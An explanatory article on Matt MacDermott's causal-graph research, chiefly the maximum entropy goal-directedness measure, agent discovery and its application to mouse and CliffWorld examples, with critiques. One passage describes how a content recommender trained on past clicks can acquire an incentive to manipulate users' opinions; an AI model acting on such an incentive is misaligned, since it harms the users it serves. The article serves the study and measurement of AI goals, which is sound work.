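# Measuring Goal-Directedness and Classifying Decision Theories with Causal Graphs: The Work of Matt MacDermott and the Causal Incentives Working Group

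## The two questions and the causal models behind them

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm or perhaps some AI systems. Two questions about agents are hard to make precise. The first is when we are justified in saying that a system pursues a goal. The second is what an agent may infer from its own choice, since choosing an action also teaches the agent something about what kind of agent it is. The computer scientist Matt MacDermott and his co-authors have worked on both questions using causal graphs, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another stands for direct causal influence.

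Both questions matter in practice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that many concerns about harm from AI involve systems that pursue goals, then proposes a measure of goal-directedness called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent that meets its copy learns what the copy will do by deciding what to do itself. This kind of inference matters less to humans, who rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but an AI system has source code or weights that others can copy or inspect. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) therefore expect AI systems to face such situations often.

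The work belongs to the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020 to study incentives and AI safety with causal models. MacDermott joined while writing a PhD at Imperial College London under Francesco Belardinelli. He told the Future of Life Institute at the time that he wanted to understand what goals are, how agents get them and what they do about them. He later became a research scientist at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and in January 2026 moved to the funder Coefficient Giving as an associate program officer for technical AI safety.

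### A mouse as a causal network

The running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right (S) with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right (D), and either gets the cheese or does not (T). An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse sees the cheese, and arrows run from both S and D to T.

A causal Bayesian network consists of such a graph, without cycles, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying these gives the probability of every combination of outcomes:

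P(S, D, T) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D)

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time and always gets it when it does. Then the probability that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left and the mouse eats is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The corresponding case on the right also has probability 0.4, and the two cases where the mouse misses the cheese have probability 0.1 each.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. If an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it down on the left, the mouse's eyesight no longer has any bearing on where it ends up. The factor P(D | S) drops out of the product and the others stay as they were:

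P(S, T | do(D = left)) = P(S) · P(T | S, D = left)

If the experimenter moves the mouse left, it eats with probability 0.5, because the cheese is on the left half the time. If an observer instead sees the mouse go left on its own, the move is evidence about where the cheese is, and the probability that the mouse eats is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Decision theories differ on which of these two calculations an agent should apply to its own action.

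The joint probabilities alone do not determine the interventional answer. *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a sprinkler and a lawn, and the same is true of the mouse. The same probabilities for S and D also fit a graph with an arrow from D to S, in which putting the mouse on the left would bring the cheese to the left four times in five. Only drawing the arrow from S to D rules this out. An arrow has a definite meaning only if it is clear how to measure and set each variable.

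### Decisions, utilities and mechanisms

Influence diagrams were originally used to help people make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained towards an objective. Their causal influence diagram has three types of variable: chance, decision and utility. Chance variables work as before. A decision variable has no probability distribution until an agent supplies one, and an arrow into it means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail. Utility variables are the quantities the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave them.

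For the mouse, S remains a chance variable, D becomes a decision, and T gains a child U, which is +1 if the mouse has the cheese and −1 if it does not. The distribution P(D | S) is now unspecified. A policy specifies it and turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal Bayesian network, which we can use to compute expected utility. The 80% policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for one that always goes to the cheese.

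When the agent makes more than one move, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a causal influence diagram shaped like a chain. Each step has a state, a decision and a utility. The agent sees the current state, the utility depends on that state, and the next state depends only on the current state and decision. The mouse example fits this form if the state records where both the mouse and the cheese are. Having the cheese is then a feature of the next state and needs no separate variable. If the mouse could only smell which side the cheese was on and did not know its own position, the process would be partially observable.

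None of these models has a variable for the policy. MacDermott and colleagues add one in their paper on decision theories, using what they call a mechanised causal Bayesian network. Each ordinary, or "object-level", variable gets one extra parent, called its mechanism variable. The mechanism variable determines how the ordinary variable responds to its other parents. D's mechanism, D̃, is the mouse's decision rule, for instance "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". T's mechanism, T̃, determines what the mouse gets for going each way. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow from T̃ to D̃ means that the mouse would follow a different rule if its moves had different results. If someone had studied the mouse and could predict its move, there would be an arrow from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction. A single move would then be evidence about the prediction, because it is evidence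 about the rule.

### Dennett's test for having a goal

Anyone can relabel D as a decision and attach a utility to T, but the relabelled diagram may not describe the system fairly. To judge whether it does, MacDermott and his co-authors rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will behave as designed, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest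 sense, "whatever its innards", as the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) puts it.

Dennett's strategy works on people, on clams, and on a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because taking it would lead to the loss of a rook. It works more modestly on a thermostat, and Dennett even includes lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to ground. If the strategy works to some extent on nearly everything, a useful test has to measure how well it works compared with some baseline. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly read Dennett as allowing talk of goals to the extent that it helps with prediction, and MEG measures that help relative to random guessing.

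### Finding agents by experiment

Two years earlier MacDermott had co-written a different formal account, also inspired by Dennett. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that agents act for reasons, and defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent on this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because although it reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could, it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

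Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise (X), and it finds the cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 (U). Going right gets the mouse the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If q changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese goes left instead. An arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D represents this response.

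Kenton and colleagues turned this into a two-stage procedure. To find the arrows, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. To find out what the agent wants for its own sake, the experimenter cuts links. If the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so position matters to it only as a means. The mouse still responds to the location of the cheese when U has no further effects, and stops only if its own choice has no effect on anything. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility. Kenton and colleagues proved that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally. The labels can be wrong if an assumption fails. For example, the procedure identifies a robot and a human who share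 one utility as a single agent.

Researchers have already used the approach to correct a safety argument. Everitt and colleagues had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, and had concluded from the influence diagram that such a system has no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues (Everitt among them) observed that developers commonly build the user model from past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the user model comes from such data, so the difference appears only in the graph with mechanisms.

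On this account, an installed thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although Dennett's strategy works on it. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), the training process adapts and so counts as an agent, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals, but it is awkward for anyone who has only the finished policy and wants to know how far it pursues a goal.

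### From adaptation to prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives several reasons for taking a different approach. The main one is that Kenton and colleagues require the modeller to say in advance which variables are mechanisms, but MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the theory defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In the mouse example, the location of the cheese, S, determines how T responds to D, which is what a mechanism does. The procedure finds an agent if the modeller labels the variables accordingly, but not if the modeller leaves them all as ordinary variables, even though the causal model is essentially the same.

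Kenton and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that we think of the mouse as facing the same task repeatedly. A change to a mechanism then lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one trial. This gives the labels a meaning when trials are repeated, but the formal definition does not require repetition, and for a one-off decision the modeller must still choose which label to apply. A reader commenting on the forum post *Discovering agents* argued that the labelling is inconsistent even within the paper, because the decision rule counts as a mechanism in one example, while the model of the user in the recommender example is treated as an ordinary variable even though it functions as a mechanism.

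A second complaint is that the discovery procedure gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Dennett sees agency as a matter of degree, and the working group agrees. In a forum post on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank a human as more agentic than a fish and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. They also say that the Go-playing program AlphaGo surpasses humans in coherence but has far fewer options. A measure of predictive accuracy gives a number on a continuous scale. The two methods also handle utility differently. The discovery procedure needs a variable already in the model to serve as the utility, which in the mouse's case is T. In MEG, the utility is a hypothesis about the mouse's mind and is added to the model as a new variable, which is closer to what Dennett meant by ascribing a desire.

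MacDermott and colleagues call the earlier algorithm theoretical, perhaps because it needs so many comparisons. In the first mouse example, the three variables and their three mechanisms make thirty ordered pairs. Even if each of these six had only two values, each pair would have to be tested under up to sixteen settings of the other four, for a total of up to 480 comparisons. Many of these would involve changing the mouse's world and waiting for it to adapt. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that faster search methods exist, but the experimenter would still have to be able to intervene on every mechanism, including the decision rule.

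With the change of approach, MEG considers only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure by Laurent Orseau and co-authors, based on how far a goal compresses a description of behaviour, for the same limitation, because it means the measure may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's main drawback is that a score obtained in one environment need not hold in another. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues' experiments would require, might fix this.

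## How maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined and computed

To calculate MEG, MacDermott and colleagues go through four steps:

1. Choose which variables in the causal model to treat as decisions, and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every expected utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
3. From these policies, take the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
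4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict what it will do, because two systems with the same goal can differ in skill. If we predicted that a mouse that wants cheese always reaches it, a single wrong turn would prove us wrong. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a definition under which suboptimal agents can also count as goal-directed, so they make a separate prediction for each attainable level of expected utility.

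Usually many policies attain the same expected utility. With cheese worth +1 and no cheese worth −1, the 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. So does a mouse that always finds cheese on the left but finds cheese on the right only 60% of the time. To choose between them, MEG uses the principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It says to pick the most random distribution that fits the known constraints, because any other adds an unfounded assumption. Gleave and Toyer (2022) also describe a game-theoretic justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy choice minimizes the forecaster's expected loss.

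Entropy, the standard measure of randomness, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ for a choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mouse that is right 80% of the time on both sides has an entropy of 0.50, while the lopsided mouse averages 0.34. The maximum entropy prediction for an expected utility of 0.6 is therefore the even-handed policy.

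When there are several decisions, the relevant quantity is causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each decision given what the agent observes when making it. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions would be the wrong quantity because it also includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

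For a single decision d in a situation s, the maximum entropy policies all have the same form:

π(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher expected utility. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This is one half when β is 0, approaches 1 as β grows, and falls below one half when β is negative, so that the mouse tends to avoid the cheese. Varying β from −∞ to ∞ therefore covers every expected utility from −1 to 1.

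### The definition and the mouse's score

MacDermott and colleagues define the maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to a utility function U as

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U at every attainable expected utility, and the sum runs over the decision variables D. Pa_D is the set of variables the decision-maker observes. |dom(D)| is the number of available actions, so a uniform random guess gives each action probability 1/|dom(D)|. E_π averages over what the system actually does.

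The logarithms measure accuracy. Each is the log of the probability that a prediction gave to the action the system took. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes score very low. The negative of the average log is the cross-entropy, a common measure of error in machine learning.

For the 80% mouse, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2. The expected log-probability is

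0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69 whatever the mouse does. MEG is the best-fitting policy's score minus the random guess's score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues give the best-fitting policy's expected utility as 0.8, but that is its probability of reaching the cheese, and its expected utility is 0.6. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable in the limit of infinite β, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

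One can read these scores as amounts of evidence. MEG is the average log of the ratio between the probability of the behaviour under the goal hypothesis and its probability under random choice. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds of the goal hypothesis, so ten runs multiply them by 1,024. Ten typical runs of the 80% mouse multiply them by about 7.

When only a record of behaviour is available, one can estimate MEG by replacing the expectation with an average over the recorded runs. This estimate is consistent, but it is unbiased only for a prediction fixed in advance, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased without that condition. Choosing the best-fitting prediction after seeing the data inflates the estimate in small samples. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0, but a single recorded move always fits either β = ∞ or β = −∞ perfectly, which gives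 an estimate of 0.69.

### Three properties

First, MEG does not change if we multiply the utility function by any nonzero number or add a constant to it. A utility function usually has no natural units, so a score that depended on the units would mean little. MEG stays the same because if U₂ = aU₁ + b, the policies with expected utility u under U₁ are exactly those with expected utility au + b under U₂. The most random of these policies is the same in both cases, so the two utility functions give the same set of predictions.

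The multiplier may be negative, so a policy that minimises a utility scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They add that the two can easily be separated by making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. A later measure, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), is negative when performance is worse than random.

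Second, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all the decisions. It cannot be negative because the candidates always include the uniformly random policy, which is the most random way to attain its own expected utility and predicts exactly as well as random guessing. This argument replaced the original proof after a reader objected on a forum that the negative cross-entropy has no lower limit. One of the paper's authors agreed that the proof failed, but kept the result. A uniformly random policy scores exactly 0, since no prediction of it can beat the uniform one.

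Other policies can also score 0, because MEG measures only the predictability that the goal explains. A mouse that always goes left is entirely predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, and any prediction based on it wanting or avoiding cheese does worse than a random guess.

The upper bound holds because no log-probability exceeds 0. A policy reaches the bound if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one, because it is then deterministic and no other policy attains the same expected utility. The same forum reader worried that reaching the bound depends heavily on the policy being unique in this way. Suppose a mouse has three exits, with cheese behind two of them, and always takes the first of those two. It behaves optimally, but the best prediction from its goal gives the two exits with cheese equal probability. Its MEG is therefore log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 instead of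 the maximum log 3 = 1.10. The author replied that the lower score is appropriate, since following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal. At the extreme, every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, and none should get a high score for it.

Thirdly, MEG is 0 if the decisions have no causal influence on the utility. Every policy then attains the same expected utility, so the only available prediction is the most random policy, which is the uniform one. Correlation between the decisions and the utility is not enough for a positive score. For example, the 80% mouse's moves are good evidence of where the cheese is, but they do not affect its location, so the mouse scores 0 for any utility function that depends only on that location.

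### The difference from inverse reinforcement learning

Most of these techniques come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Brian Ziebart and co-authors introduced the maximum causal entropy version. The modeller lists some features of the outcome and looks for the most random policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. This policy has the same exponential form as above, with a weighted sum of features in place of βU, and the modeller interprets the weights as the demonstrator's utility function.

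Ziebart's method finds which goal best fits a system, whereas MEG measures how well a given goal fits it. Ziebart's method returns only utilities that are linear in the chosen features. Practitioners often replace the weighted sum of features with a nonlinear function, such as a neural network. According to Gleave and Toyer, this seems to work well but loses the original justification from maximum entropy.

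If we measured goal-directedness by putting a known utility function directly into Ziebart's formula, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1, the result would depend on the units of utility. The table shows the expected log-probability of each mouse's behaviour for utilities of ±1 (U) and ±2 (2U).

| Prediction | Probability of going to the cheese | Perfect mouse | 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, with β fixed at 1 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
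| 2U, with β fixed at 1 | 0.98 | −0.018 | −0.82 |
| Best β for each mouse | 1 or 0.8 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Random guess | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues quote −0.13 and −0.018 to show that, with β fixed, the mouse would seem more goal-directed towards 2U than towards U. Those figures are for the perfect mouse, but the MEG of 0.19 they compare them with is for the 80% mouse. For the 80% mouse the order reverses, and the prediction from 2U is worse than a random guess because it is too confident about a mouse that errs one time in five. In either case, fixing β is a problem because doubling the utility changes the result. MEG avoids this because doubling the utility halves the best β, from log 2 to half of log 2, and leaves the predicted policy unchanged.

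### When the goal is unknown

Often we don't have an exact utility function to test. For example, we might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend MEG to a class of utility functions by taking the highest score that any member of the class achieves. They also define MEG with respect to a set of target variables as the highest score over all utility functions of those variables.

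If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, rescaling leaves only three cases to check: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The first two score the same and the third scores 0, so the 80% mouse again gets 0.19.

The targets must include a variable the decisions affect, but they can include other variables too. For example, a robot might always go left or right as instructed, with each instruction equally likely. No utility function of its final position predicts its moves better than chance, since it ends up on each side equally often. If the targets also include the instruction, a utility function that rewards ending up on the instructed side predicts every move, and the score rises from 0 to 0.69.

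### Means that look like ends

An agent that pursues a distant outcome usually has to bring about nearer ones first. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. They call the nearer outcome a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent appears to want it for its own sake.

Let N be the nearer variables and F the further ones. The condition is that N screens off F from the decisions, meaning that in the causal graph N blocks every path between the decisions and F. Once we know N, the decisions then tell us nothing more about F. The theorem is that MEG for N is at least as high as MEG for F. To prove it, take any utility function over F and give each value of N the expected utility that follows from it:

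U_N(n) = Σ_f P(F = f | N = n) · U_F(f)

Because of the screening-off condition, P(F = f | N = n) is the same under every policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_N as under U_F, and the two functions have the same maximum entropy policies. Any prediction available from a utility over F is thus also available from a utility over N, and the best score from a larger set of predictions cannot be lower. (The published proof prints the final inclusion between the two sets the wrong way round, but the argument supports the theorem as stated.)

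Suppose the mouse survives the winter with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.5 if it does not, and we ascribe to it a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death. The construction then gives cheese a utility of 0.9 and no cheese a utility of 0.5. These utilities are a rescaling of +1 and −1, so the 80% mouse scores 0.19 for survival, the same as for cheese. If cheese made no difference to survival, the mouse would score 0 for survival but still 0.19 for cheese.

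MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there is no need to look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of goals, since an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds only if "tomorrow" includes everything about tomorrow through which today's decisions are connected to next week. The condition fails for the obedient robot, which scores 0.69 for obeying and 0 for its position. Its position does not screen off its decision from whether it obeyed, because the instruction influences both the decision and whether a given position counts as obedience. The theorem also means that a high score for N is not enough to tell whether N is a means or an end. Kenton and colleagues try to establish this by cutting causal links.

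### Computing MEG over many steps

With a sequence of decisions, comparing the immediate utilities of actions is no longer enough, because an early action affects which later ones are worth taking. For Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues use Ziebart's soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last step and calculates a value Q for each action d in each state s. At the last step Q is the expected utility. At earlier steps, with s′ as the next state and d′ as the next action, it is

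Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_t+1(d′ | s′)) | d, s ]

The model policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t(d | s)).

Ordinary value iteration uses the value of the best next action where this formula has the logarithm of a sum. The soft version adds a bonus for randomness. If two actions have utilities +1 and −1 and β is log 2, the soft value is log(2.5) / log 2 = 1.32, which is the expected utility of 0.6 plus the entropy of 0.50 divided by β. The model policy therefore favours states with several reasonable options, which is necessary to maximise its total entropy.

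MacDermott and colleagues prove that each attainable expected utility in an MDP has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy always has this form for some β, which is infinite at the lowest and highest attainable utilities. For utilities in between, they apply Ziebart's result with the utility function as the only feature. Finding the policy therefore requires searching only for the right value of β, rather than over a whole set of policies.

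The algorithm finds that number by repeatedly changing β in proportion to the gradient of the predictive accuracy. This gradient is the system's expected utility minus the model's, so β rises when the system does better than the model and falls when it does worse. For the 80% mouse, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the model's expected utility is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6, so β rises to 0.6. The model's expected utility is now 0.54, so β rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and converges to log 2, or 0.693. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower peak. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69. The algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal model, but it must be able to run policies in the environment.

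The search ends when the model and the system have the same expected utility. Gleave and Toyer derive a formula for the expected log-probability of behaviour under such a model. In MEG's notation, and leaving out a constant, it is β times the difference between the system's expected utility and the soft value of the starting state. For the 80% mouse this is 0.69 × (0.6 − 1.32) = −0.50, as before. The formula depends on the system only through its expected utility, so two policies with the same expected utility always have the same MEG. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, although its moves are easier to predict for anyone who knows its habits. The slope of MEG with respect to expected utility is the best-fitting β, so the score rises steadily as performance moves away from the random policy's in either direction. The author who replied on the forum had suggested this from memory, without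 a proof.

If the utility function is unknown, it can be a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The second algorithm adjusts θ along with β, using the system's average of the utility's gradient minus the model's. (The exact gradient has an extra factor of β, which affects only the size of the step while β is positive. The published listing also has a misprint, adding the step to β where it should add it to θ.)

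Accuracy is generally not concave in a network's parameters, so the search may stop at a local maximum below the true one. Since the true maximum is at least as high as the accuracy found, the result is a lower bound on MEG for the utility functions the network can represent, and so also for the target variables it takes as input. The bound is only approximate in larger environments, where one would have to estimate the soft values and expected utilities by sampling. A high score is evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but the search may miss such a goal and return a low score.

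## What the measure shows in tests, and what it misses

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up, towards the cliff. The agent gets +10 for being on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For known-utility MEG, they scored each policy against this reward. For unknown-utility MEG, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

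### Easier goals and clumsier policies

One experiment enlarged the goal region from 1 square to 4 and scored the optimal policy for each size. The other replaced a growing share of the optimal policy's moves with random ones.

| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
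| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |

These scores are much higher than the mouse's because each run contains many decisions. A typical run of the optimal policy with one goal square multiplies the odds of the goal hypothesis over random choice by e^37.8, or about 26 quadrillion, compared with only about 11 for a typical run with 10% random moves.

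Known-utility MEG falls as the goal region grows, apart from a small rise at 4 squares. As with the mouse that had cheese behind two of its three exits, success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. Unknown-utility MEG hardly changes, because the optimal policy still goes to the nearest goal squares even when many others would earn the same reward. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behaviour better than the real reward does.

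The score of 34.3 in the first row is too low. The real reward depends only on which square the agent is on, so a network that takes the square as input should be able to represent it almost exactly. The best score over all the network's utility functions should then be at least about 37.8. The shortfall of 3.5 is larger than the reported margin of 2.6, which suggests that the search missed the best utility function. In the other rows the unknown-utility score is higher than the known-utility score, so this check can't show whether the search fell short there too.

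The known-utility score drops to 2.4 when only 10% of moves are random, probably because MEG models an imperfect agent as one that rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas these policies move at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Their falls greatly lower the expected utility, and only a very random model policy does equally badly. The neural network can learn a utility function with a milder penalty for the cliff, which may be why the unknown-utility score is still 26.1.

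### Access, cost and the choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop and expect the computation to become intractable in large environments. The algorithms also have to run other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. Scoring a content recommender, for example, would require knowing how users would react to recommendations it has never made.

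The score also depends heavily on the choice of target variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese but 0.69 for going left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. They avoid the trivial result by choosing targets that exclude the actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving out the variable the system is optimising can make the score misleadingly low, so a system with a low score may still have a goal.

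MEG reflects behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two policies that are identical except for their first move can have scores that differ by any amount if that move leads to different parts of the environment.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

This last limit is partly a limit of behavioural evidence in general. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another. Their main results assume more than MEG does. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, that the agent maximises it exactly, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the original environment.

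Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already at a good level, A always works and B works half the time. Among the other 60%, each works a third of the time. The system therefore prefers A. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that brings blood pressure to the good level. Will the system still prefer A?

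We can't tell whether the system believes A or B is better after the change. In the first group, A's advantage contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the second group responds to treatment at the new blood pressure, so the system's belief about that group could contribute anything from a 0.6 advantage for B to a 0.6 advantage for A. Overall, the system may believe that A's advantage is anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the observations, one in which A is better after the change and one in which B is. If more than two thirds of patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same success rates, A's known advantage in the first group would outweigh any possible advantage for B in the second, and an observer could rule out B.

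If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any of its possible choices. Uncertainty about the system's goal also reduces the lower limit on A's advantage. If the system pursues its own idea of health, and we know only that this agrees with the intended measure in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

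Observing the agent in several environments narrows these ranges. This supports MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion to compute MEG under interventions, although doing so would require even more access to the environment.

### Is there a fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and they worry that every mouse counts as pursuing it. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

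MEG is 0 in both cases because every policy earns the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which is the right answer for all of them. On the black hole, they say the answer depends on how one formalises the problem. The score would change if the utility function distinguished between arriving from the left and from the right, but the hypothesis would then be about a different goal.

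Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. If it only ever meets one kind of cheese, "wants cheese" and "wants this kind of cheese" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. *The Veto Variable (2026)*, which uses MEG in an argument about human override of AI systems, acknowledges a similar limit: a high score shows that the behaviour fits some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own.

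In CliffWorld, the reward a policy is optimal for can score lower than another utility function, not just tie with it. The optimal policy for 4 goal squares scores 18.9 for its own reward, but 35.4 for the best utility function found with the network. Someone who took the highest-scoring utility function as the agent's goal would conclude that the goal was to reach only the nearest squares. One could test that conclusion by blocking those squares and seeing whether the agent went to the others.

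Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If each mouse's move depends on the other's, the graph has a cycle, which causal Bayesian networks do not allow. We can remove the cycle by splitting time into steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, and then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. But computing MEG requires knowing what would happen if the first mouse behaved quite differently. The second mouse might think a move away from the cheese is a bluff, in which case its response depends on what it believes about the first. Game theory has methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

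They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and they would rather study goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they define MEG relative to chosen variables and follow Dennett in tying talk of goals to prediction.

### Inability or unwillingness

Tom Everitt, one of MEG's authors, raises another objection with Cristina Gârbacea and other co-authors in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They argue that measures like MEG confuse goal-directedness with task performance, which may depend more on ability. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 whether it is doing its best with poor eyesight or sees perfectly well and doesn't care much.

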